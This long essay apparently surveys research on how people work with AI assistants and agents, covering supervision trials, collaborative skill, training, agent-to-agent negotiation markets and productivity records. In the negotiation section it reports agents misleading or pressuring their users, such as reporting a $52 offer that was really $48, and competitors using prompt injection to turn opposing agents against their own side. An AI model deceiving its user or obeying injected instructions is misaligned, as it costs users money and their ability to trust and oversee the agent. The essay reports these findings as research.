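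A few trials have studied people working with AI agents that act on their own. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a game of ordering stock for a shop. They tested their AI methods on models from the second half of 2025, such as Gemini 3 Flash. When the AI recommended each order and the person made the final decision, teams scored 0.534 on a scale of profit, compared with 0.482 for the AI alone. When the AI placed the orders and the person could only give it guidance every four rounds, teams scored 0.464, slightly worse than the AI alone.

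Baek and colleagues also estimated how many people did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. Nobody played the same game both with and without the AI, so the researchers compared whole groups. Suppose the AI alone scores 0.5, and 20% of people score above 0.6 without it, compared with 60% with it. Then at least 40% of people must be able to score above 0.6 with the AI but not without it, which means they beat both their own score and the AI's. In the study's data, this minimum share was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. The method can't identify which people these are.

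If Dana decides every order herself, though, she can direct far fewer agents. People added the most in this game in the setting that also takes the most of their time, and the trial measured profit per game rather than per hour of attention.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Alibaba in August 2024 in which 302 customer-service workers each supervised an AI agent that handled some standard chats while they handled other chats, and 345 others handled every chat themselves. The agent's chats were shorter but got lower ratings from customers. Workers with an agent paid more attention to the harder chats they still handled, switching away from them less often. Overall, service became faster and its quality barely changed.

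Supervisors' results depended on when they took over. They could usually rescue a chat when the agent couldn't solve a problem. When a monitoring system passed them a customer who was already angry, they tended to write fewer messages and offer fewer solutions. Those who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer got upset, did better. Choosing that moment looks like a skill in directing agents, but the lottery randomized only who got an agent, not when people intervened, so some early interventions may have succeeded because those customers were easier to please.

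Two people can also get different results because the same agent suits one of them better. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make advertisements in October 2024, and used a line of instructions to give each agent a random personality. Extraverted people made worse advertisements, by about 0.4 standard deviations, when their agent was told to be conscientious. Part of what looks like a difference in skill could therefore disappear if people could adjust their agents, or if agents adapted to them.

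### Working alone and working with an AI

Most of these trials sort people by a single measure of ability, such as experience or education, and compare the gains of those at the top and bottom. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, instead estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI.

The study analysed an existing dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone. Each was then randomly assigned one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and answered nine more questions with its help, earning ten cents for each correct answer.

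The raw scores are hard to compare because people answered different questions. If Dana gets three right and Ruth gets two, Dana may just have had easier ones. But on average about five people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with an AI, so Riedl and Weidmann could estimate how hard each question was in both situations. Their model then has two parts:

log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty alone

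log-odds of a right answer with AI = collaborative ability − difficulty with AI

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability, in which 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. The model estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers at once. Three answers give very little information about one person, so the model pulls each person's estimates towards the average, and Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the group.

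To check whether two abilities were necessary, they fitted a simpler model with one ability per person and compared how well each model predicted answers that weren't used to fit it. The two-ability model was clearly better. They also found that people who worked well with AI on questions it could answer alone tended to work well with it on questions it couldn't, which suggests that collaborative ability is more than a willingness to copy.

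People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. GPT-4o raised their chance of a right answer by about 24 percentage points and Llama by about 16, although Llama got only 39% right by itself. The weakest people gained most, which narrowed the spread in ability. Its variance fell by about 59% (from 1.39 to 0.58) and its standard deviation by about 35%, so the typical gap between two people shrank by about a third.

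AI also changed how people ranked. The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.34, where 1 would mean that the people who did best alone also did best with AI. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to measure. The two abilities are distinct, but probably less so than the first figure suggests.

In a further model, Riedl and Weidmann split collaborative ability into a part that solo ability predicts and a part that it doesn't. People who were one point better alone were only 0.46 points better with an AI, so AI roughly halved the advantage of solo skill. People who were one standard deviation better on the remaining part, the skill specific to working with AI, were about 0.65 points better with an AI.

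Suppose Ruth is one point above average alone, Dana is one point below, and Dana is the better of the two at working with AI. She is one standard deviation above average and Ruth is one below. On a question that an average person has an even chance of getting right:

| | Ruth | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73% | 27% |
| With AI, if they were equally good at working with it | 61% | 39% |
| With AI, given their actual skill at working with it | 45% | 55% |

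The second row shows AI substituting for the skill people have without it, and the third shows people who are better at using AI gaining more from it. Both effects happen at once, and whether a trial finds a narrower gap depends on how its participants differ and how the trial groups them.

This explains much of the disagreement between the trials. Education mostly measures solo skill, so when Cruces and colleagues gave people a task that GPT-4.1 could largely do, the gap between education groups shrank. It didn't disappear, partly because the more educated also used the assistant better. In Kenya, results depended on how well people judged advice, which the AI adviser could not do for them. Subject knowledge probably contributes to both abilities, since Anthropic found that people who knew the subject got more out of Claude Code.

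The explanation doesn't fit the Kenyan results perfectly. Riedl and Weidmann found nobody who could confidently be called worse off on average with an AI, but the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya lost revenue. A second dataset they analysed, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice but couldn't discuss it, may be a better comparison. People did worse with the advice than without it on every question the AI got wrong. The entrepreneurs could ask follow-up questions, but they couldn't look up the right answer and learned only later, from their sales, whether the advice was good.

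Riedl and Weidmann suspect that part of collaborative ability is theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. For example, a user might tell the AI, "You can't see the diagram, so I'll describe it." The researchers had AI models rate people's messages for signs of this ability. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not detectably better alone. However, the ratings come from the messages, and a clear, complete message may get a better answer whatever its author was thinking.

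Quiz scores also have a maximum, and the gap narrowed partly because strong people had little room to improve. Today's best models would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, in which case everyone who copied them would get nearly full marks and both abilities would stop mattering. Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger models to make collaborative ability more valuable, because in their data it helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. That seems more likely for open-ended work, which has no maximum score. The study also covers only one person chatting with one model, so it doesn't show who is good at supervising ten agents.

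In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. A lottery assigned each student to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except language models. Those with ChatGPT scored 56% on the final exam, and the others 48%. Students who were good at prompting AI and checking its answers gained more from ChatGPT, but neither high grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most.

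This looks like collaborative ability, but Anand and Idan are unclear about how they measured it. They list it among the skills students rated in themselves beforehand, and later say they inferred it from behaviour. The students were also learning about language models, so those who already used them well may have had an advantage that they wouldn't have had if they had been studying contract law.

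*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* may soon provide a much larger test, with programmers. Its registration lists 6,806 employees, of whom about 5,000 are expected to take part. Before randomly assigning access to AI, the researchers measure six kinds of expertise, including coding knowledge, fluid intelligence and expertise with AI. Each participant gets one set of tasks as formal assignments and another as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical client. In the second set, participants have to work out what the client needs. If expertise with AI matters more there, that would support the idea that deciding what to ask AI for is the skill that lasts.

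### Can people learn to work with AI?

If training can quickly improve people's ability to work with AI, then a gap in effective use is temporary, and employers and schools could fix it. The evidence that training can do this is encouraging but thin, and most of it measures something slightly different.

Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners in their ChatGPT group a roadmap of what to study and in what order. These students averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for other beginners with ChatGPT, but this difference is only weakly significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. Their scores also varied less (a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22), and those who were worst at working with AI benefited most. Making another group study for four hours a day instead of three had no effect, so extra time didn't make up for a lack of skill. With a roadmap, students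 have fewer decisions to make, but they don't learn to use AI better, so they might be no better at the next topic.

Structured prompts may work in a similar way. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which students reviewed construction engineering material with only the lecture slides, with an AI, or with an AI and a framework for writing prompts. The framework made little difference to remembering facts, but it helped with questions that needed explanation and reasoning. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the 95 students took the test without AI. Students who had used the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides-only group, while those who had used AI without it scored 0.09 above. The difference is large, but the trial was small, and it measured what students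 learned, not what they could produce with AI.

*Prompt Coach* (2026) tests training in prompting more directly. Fifteen professional developers wrote prompts for coding tasks before and after working with an AI tutor, and their average score for prompt quality rose from 63 to 72. Most of the improvement came from giving the AI more of the relevant context, while the clarity of the prompts didn't change. But better prompts matter only if they lead to better code, and the study had no untrained comparison group, so the developers might have improved simply by doing the exercise twice.

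None of these studies shows that the skill lasts. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) covers a longer period. It randomly assigned students in the eighth week of an introductory programming course to one of four kinds of lesson on using AI to learn. Brief instruction improved how they asked AI for help. About six weeks later, during their final exam, they took another test on paper, without AI. That test could measure what they remembered of the lesson, but not whether they got better results when using AI.

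Other trials also tested what people could do without AI after a delay. Reyes found that students who used AI to explain ideas wrote better essays a week later without it, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains as soon as they had to work alone. Lobentanzer describes a trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for those who had studied without it. These results give some support to Catalini and colleagues' concern that people who hand routine work to AI won't learn to check it.

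To test whether skill with AI lasts, researchers would need to measure how well people do with an AI, train a random half of them, and bring everyone back several months later to do new tasks with a newer model. If the trained half still did better, they would have learned skills that last and carry over between models.

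## Experiments in which agents face each other: the user's skill against the model's quality

In most of the trials with one person and one AI, one participant's success did not leave anyone else worse off. A student who learned more with ChatGPT, for example, did not lower her classmates' marks. Power is relative, so the experiments that come closest to measuring it are those in which people's agents deal with each other.

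Bargaining over a price is the simplest case. Suppose Ruth would sell a desk for anything above $100 and Dana would pay up to $200 for it. If their agents settle on $150, each gains $50. If Dana's agent is better and gets the desk for $110, Dana gains $90 and Ruth gains $10. If Ruth then gets an equally good agent, the price returns to $150, and the only lasting change may be that both pay more for their agents. An agent's absolute quality affects whether the two sides find each other and reach a deal, which benefits both. The price depends on the agents' relative quality, as in Tullock's formula for contests.

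### When one side has the better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled in Slack, and nobody could advise them or veto a deal. Afterwards, the employees met and handed over the goods.

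Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people and the same belongings. Only one version counted, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the real market, and 782 deals across all four.

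| | Advantage of an Opus agent over a Haiku agent | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | No |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | Borderline |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | No |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | No |

The average item sold for about $20, so each price difference is about an eighth of that. If an Opus agent sold an item to a Haiku agent, the price would be higher than in the reverse case by about a quarter of the average price. People completed 5.7 deals per market on average, so two extra deals is also a large difference. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

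The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because the lottery assigned models to people but did not match buyers with sellers. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of their advantage came from searching rather than haggling. Raw averages are even harder to interpret. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but that gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference that Anthropic estimated for the same item, so the two groups were probably buying different things.

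The size of the advantage also depends on the market. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study of simulated retail bargaining in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. A better agent may have more room to move the price of a broken bike, whose value is unclear, than the price of a shop's product, which has a list price.

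All of this is a difference in access, because nobody in Project Deal got the better model through skill. To see whether people's own choices mattered, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the gain fell to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who had asked for it paid no less than other buyers.

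Anthropic's experiment provided good evidence that the model mattered but too little to say whether the instructions did. Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its figures support this less firmly than they seem to. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, but the reported uncertainty implies a margin of error of about $4. They might really have saved $3 per item, which is more than Opus buyers saved. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, not far from the 6.6 points for Opus.

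### People who did worse may not notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. People were slightly more satisfied with deals that Opus had made for them, but the difference could be due to chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

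This is weaker evidence than the fairness scores suggest. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so even if 70% of all people did, a sample this small would show it only about half the time. An average of 4 on the fairness scale can also hide unfair deals. If 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller, someone who overpays for a lamp and undersells a bike would give a 1 and a 7, which average to 4. People may also reasonably care about more than price, so someone might prefer the market where she paid $3 too much for a book she loves.

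Still, participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas real customers won't see what a better agent would have got them. Someone who can't find a tax form online knows she has failed, but someone whose agent sells her bike for $38 doesn't know she could have got more, so she has no reason to practise, change her instructions or pay for a better model. If people can't see their losses, gaps in both access and skill could last longer than they did with the internet.

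Some failures are easier to spot, as in Stanford HAI's example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on a phone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Users may miss others even if they stay in touch with the agent. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, in some of which one side had a simulated user to consult. In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled or pressured that user. For example, one agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Agents misled or pressured users even when the users sent only bland, fixed messages. This behavior was unrelated to how well the agent did, so a good price did not indicate an honest report.

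### When everyone has the same model

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same goal and the same AI, and varied only who wrote the instructions. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal between those prices divided $4,000 of value between them. If the agents failed to agree, both sides got nothing. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions, and could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting. Their bonus was the average gain of their two agents divided by 1,000. Other participants negotiated the same sale themselves, in real time.

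Delegating negotiation to agents did not make results more alike in one study, which suggests that sharing a model did not make everyone bargain in the same way. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by eLLMo, compares 299 people who wrote instructions for agents with 304 who negotiated in person. eLLMo sells simulated customers and so has an interest in the finding. It reports that the variance of results was 16.5% higher among the agents, which makes the typical distance from the average only about 8% larger. It also reports that about 35% of deals between people split the gain evenly, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. If a sense of fairness stops strong bargainers from taking everything, delegation may weaken that limit.

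Some of the spread is luck, because a language model responds differently each time to identical instructions. To separate luck from authorship, Imas and colleagues matched each agent with many counterparts. If Dana's selling agent keeps about $3,000 of the $4,000 against most buyers and Ruth's keeps about $1,500 against the same buyers, the difference must come from what the two women wrote, because luck would even out over many negotiations. According to eLLMo, who wrote the two agents' instructions explained about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money.

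Imas and colleagues attribute these differences to machine fluency, the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own aims. They infer it from results. Everyone had the same aim, information and model, so a person whose agents consistently got less must have written instructions that served the aim less well. The writers' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, and embeddings of the instructions, which represent the text as numbers, explained 63%. The agents were told nothing about the writers, so these characteristics must have acted through the wording.

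These results don't separate skill with AI from skill at bargaining. Someone who knows that a first offer tends to anchor the final price will tell her agent to open high, even if she is no better than anyone else at getting an agent to do what she wants. Riedl and Weidmann could estimate collaborative ability separately because the same people had also worked alone. Here, according to eLLMo, the people who bargained in person were not the ones who instructed the agents. eLLMo treats everything that the instructing people's characteristics don't explain as machine fluency, but that remainder also includes luck and knowledge of bargaining.

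eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car in person, but women's selling agents did better than men's. Skill with agents may therefore move an advantage from one group to another instead of enlarging an existing one.

A larger competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of what the successful participants wrote. The 253 participants, recruited from more than 50 countries through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. The lease and the job offer covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading, for instance, a higher rent for a longer lease.

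The researchers had another AI model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and in negotiations over several issues they earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. For example, if a warm agent reached a deal in 90% of its negotiations and took 45% of the value each time, it would get 40.5% of the available value overall, slightly more than the 38.5% for a cold agent that reached a deal in 70% and took 55%. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* correctly reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes, but a warm agent would be the wrong choice in a negotiation that is almost certain to end in a deal.

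Other successful methods had more to do with AI than with bargaining. Some authors told the agent to reason step by step before replying, and some used prompt injection, messages that trick the opposing agent into acting against its own side. A lead based on prompt injection might not last, since AI companies try to train models to resist it. The winner combined a standard framework for preparing a negotiation with methods specific to AI.

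Luck alone did not explain the differences between authors. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated from a preliminary round that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same set of instructions to win a simulated competition at least 95% of the time. But anyone can use the winning instructions once they are published, which makes them easier to copy than an experienced negotiator's judgement. A lead in machine fluency should therefore last longest where people keep their instructions secret, or where the agent needs new instructions for every job.

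### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Project Deal and the car experiment could each detect only the differences that their designs allowed, though the first seems to show that the model matters most and the second that the author does. In the car experiment and the competition, everyone's agent ran on the same model, so no difference between agents could come from the model. In his slides on the car experiment, Imas notes that better models made "not much of a difference". If both sides got the upgrade, as the design suggests, this means that a better model didn't remove the differences between authors, but it doesn't show what happens when one side has a better model than the other.

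Project Deal left little room for differences in users' skill. Claude conducted the interviews and could ask follow-up questions, which probably turned vague wishes into usable instructions. All 69 participants worked at the company that makes Claude, so few of them were likely to be bad at explaining things to it. They also wanted different things. If a participant asked his agent to be generous to his colleagues and it sold his lamp cheaply, the low price was a sign of effective use. Measuring only whether the instructions were aggressive would miss nearly everything that distinguished the car playbooks.

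The tasks differed too. An agent in Project Deal had to search more than 500 listings for things its user might like, and a stronger model might well be better at that whatever its instructions say. The car agents had only one counterpart and one price to settle, so they mostly needed a good strategy. In the competition, the choice of model probably helped participants' instructions make a difference, because Vaccaro and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini partly for how faithfully it followed instructions in their tests.

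Project Deal also stopped users from helping once trading had begun, and their help might have been valuable. In the negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, the side with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. A user who only sent bland messages made no difference, and one who gave advice only before the negotiation started raised earnings by 7.0%. These gains appeared even though agents with no user to consult had been told all of their user's preferences in advance. But the "users" were an AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so these results show that good advice can help but don't measure how much people differ in giving it. The gain was also close to zero in two games where the sides had to find trades that suited both.

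Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the successor to Project Deal, came closer to comparing the effects of the model and the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood that person's taste. The agent ordered 61% of the pairs of books the same way as the person did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

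In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model made more difference to how the negotiations came out. However, Anthropic supplied the instructions, so the result doesn't show how much users' skill at writing their own would matter. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented, which only the users could have told them. A better model helped more with bargaining, but telling the agent what one wants may have mattered more for getting a good book.

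To compare the two fairly, researchers could take a set of instructions from each of several hundred people, run every set on both a stronger and a weaker model, and match them all against the same opponents. Agents can replay the same instructions at little cost, so nobody would have to write anything twice. The results might look like this, in invented figures for the car sale:

| Average share of the $4,000 | Weaker model | Stronger model |
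|---|---|---|
| Ruth's instructions | $1,400 | $2,200 |
| Dana's instructions | $2,200 | $2,600 |

Here Dana does as well with the weaker model as Ruth does with the stronger one. Dana's lead over Ruth is worth $800 on the weaker model and $400 on the stronger, so skill would matter less as models improve. If her lead were $800 on both, skill would matter just as much with better models. If it were larger on the stronger model, skilled users would gain the most from paying for that model.

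Whether skill or the model appears to matter more would still depend on which people and which models the researchers included. The model would look decisive if they compared Opus with a chatbot from 2023, or if they studied 69 experts who all write equally good instructions. The fairest test would use models that people actually choose between, such as those on a free and a paid plan, and have members of the general public write the instructions. Having some of the same people bargain in person would show how much of machine fluency is ordinary bargaining skill.

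### Small stakes and volunteers

The stakes were low in both experiments. The median item in Project Deal sold for $12, and participants were trading with colleagues they would see the next day. In the car experiment, the bonus was at most $4 and an even split earned $2, so a participant could hardly have expected to gain more than $2 by spending another hour on her playbook. Some people who wrote poor instructions may have stopped early. With a real car at stake, they might have tried harder, copied a good playbook, or paid an expert to write one. Any of these would shrink the gap in skill, though paying experts would replace it with a gap in money.

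Volunteers probably also differ less from one another than members of the public do. People who enter an AI negotiation competition, or agree to let Claude sell their snowboard, are likely to be comfortable with AI. None of these samples includes people who ask chatbots only for recipes, for example, and their agents might do worst if they took part.

Large firms already use negotiating agents for much bigger sums. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that Walmart began using a platform from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that such systems spread gains and systematic errors across many transactions. A firm that buys $50 million of goods a year loses $1 million if its agents overpay by 2%.

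Such a firm would also find it easier than a household to notice when its agent does badly. It can compare thousands of deals, see that one version of its agent gets worse terms, and replace it within a week. One of its suppliers may have only one contract and one price, and so no way to tell whether its agent did badly. The problem Anthropic found, that people may not notice when they do worse, could therefore be much more serious for the smaller side, and the larger side would keep improving at its expense. No experiment has tested this.

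None of these experiments let participants use their winnings in another round. An Opus user who made an extra $15 couldn't spend it on a better agent, drive a rival out of the market, or become a seller's only buyer. Anthropic says that it didn't make its market especially competitive or adversarial. A longer experiment could let participants reinvest their earnings in better models or more agents over many rounds. Researchers could then check whether the same people kept winning and whether the losers changed their instructions, bought better models or stopped trading.

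## Records of output, income and influence: does heavier use turn into power?

In the negotiation experiments, people couldn't spend what their agents won, but in real work they can. Suppose Dana's agents let her finish more accounts, clients pay for them, and the money and reputation get her onto the committee that writes the rules for bookkeepers. Her use of AI has then turned into power. But any of these steps can fail. She might write reports that nobody reads, lose the gain to lower fees, or earn a good living and never influence anyone. Researchers have good records of output but much worse ones of influence.

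### Does heavier use produce more output?

Anthropic has rebuilt most of its work around AI agents, so its staff are an early test of heavy AI use. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Even if employees had done nothing but direct agents, they could have given each agent-hour only ten minutes of attention across the company, and about three in research. The real figures are lower because employees also do other work.

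The count depends on debatable choices. Wilmers and colleagues assume that everyone works 40 hours a week. If people really work 50, six to one becomes 4.8 to one. They also add up the hours of helper agents that run at the same time. They leave out waits only if they last more than 30 minutes, so agents may have spent some of the six hours waiting for a reply.

Output rose too. Each engineer made 5.1 times as many commits (saved batches of code changes) as in December 2025, salespeople closed more deals, and staff processed more contracts. But the company tripled in size within a year, and salespeople may have closed more deals because more customers wanted Claude. To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, the researchers followed 192 engineers who took up agents and 74 who didn't, and compared the two groups over time. Adopters added much more code afterwards. Their colleagues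 deleted or reverted the agents' code no more often than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase.

Engineers chose when to adopt agents, though, so a big new project may have led someone both to start using them and to write more code. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study, since the company might list its shares within weeks.

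Employees can no longer read most of what their agents write. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than ten 40-hour weeks. Engineers therefore have to decide how much unread work to accept, and they manage the risk with tests, monitoring tools and agents that review other agents. Code that survives for months is some reassurance, but it may have survived only because nobody noticed its mistakes.

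This supervision is itself work. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of interactive sessions that employees devote to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny wrongly presents this as 22% of employees' time. The researchers got the figure by having a classifier label 2,000 one-line chat summaries, which don't show how people spend the rest of the day. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

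Outside academics had better data from a more typical employer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The company gave everyone commercial AI coding tools with unlimited tokens, so differences in access can't explain much of the difference between its developers.

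The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Part of the rise affected everyone at once and may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest came as use accumulated. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and either result could be due to chance.

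The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. Most of the gain therefore came from producing more per day worked.

The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Suppose four developers each make 20 pull requests a month, then one becomes a heavy user, two become average users and one becomes a light user. If they now make 60, 23, 23 and 20, the heavy user's share of the total has risen from 25% to 48%.

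But causation may run the other way, because developers with a lot to ship use more AI. He and colleagues call the comparison descriptive for this reason. Early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than everyone else before they adopted AI. The effect also depended on the age of the project. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by 12%, and possibly not at all, in older ones. If Ruth maintained a program from 2012 and Dana started new ones, Dana would look like the better user of AI even if they were equally skilled.

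Junior engineers gained 27% and senior ones 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers gained the most, at 86%, probably because many of them had written little code before. In the study that Utrecht University describes, by contrast, only experienced programmers became more productive. That study covers about 160,000 developers but stops at the end of 2024, when AI coding tools mostly made suggestions.

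The evidence therefore shows a link between using AI and producing more software, although estimates of its size range from 14% to 46% in the same company. The evidence only suggests that heavy users gain more because they are better at using AI.

### Does more output reach anyone?

A pull request is valuable only if it leads to better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week one year earlier. Matching adopters with current non-users would have been misleading, because many apparent non-users probably use AI privately.

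Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone produced much more of everything, but the gains shrank with each step towards a finished product:

| | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

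Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work that arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, the output of a stage is:

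output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work arriving from the earlier stage and H is human effort. If H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24 when A rises to 2.8, and only to 1.26 even if A becomes infinite. But if H doubles while A is 2.8, output reaches 2.3.

Once agents produce plenty of code, a developer gains little by getting better at producing more of it, but gains a lot from having more time for the later stages. A firm can buy that time by hiring people. Dana works alone, and if she hired people too, her advantage would come partly from money. The exact numbers depend on the equal weights, which are only an illustration, but the ceiling exists whenever the elasticity is below 1.

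These estimates come mostly from public projects, so they miss software that companies write for themselves. Release counts also don't measure quality, and one large release may be worth more than ten small ones.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the extra software, tracking new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four, but total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen on any of them. A growing share of new applications fails to reach even a modest audience. The additional applications may be bad, or people may need longer to find them.

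If total use stays the same while the number of applications grows, developers compete for users' attention, and one developer's gain is roughly another's loss. People with an existing customer list or a well-known name seem likely to do best, whether or not they direct agents well. But established sellers don't always win. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Goldberg and Lam of a stock image marketplace, where an influx of AI-made pictures displaced some of the incumbents' work. They also cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

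More AI output leads to more finished products, but these increase by only a fraction as much as activity does. In the only market where Demirer and colleagues could check, more finished products have not so far led to more use by customers. Some developers may still have gained users at the expense of others.

### Reports of very productive small teams

Averages could hide a few people with extraordinary results. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year ago. The executives say these teams finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months.

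These are case reports, and Mollick doesn't say how anyone measured the teams' productivity, how many teams tried the same thing and failed, or how many companies had no such team. Executives who have spent heavily on AI also like to tell success stories. But case reports can still show that something is possible, and Mollick heard similar ones from a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank. He describes a similar experience of his own in *The Overhang* (2026), where he had AI turn a text-only adventure game from 1977 into a playable 3D one. He thinks the project would have taken a human team weeks.

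Mollick notes that these teams haven't produced a boom across their companies, which is to be expected even if the stories are true. Suppose a company of 10,000 people has five teams of three, and each member does the work of 30. Those 15 people produce as much as 450 ordinary employees, which raises the company's output by about 4%, a change an outsider would struggle to notice in the accounts.

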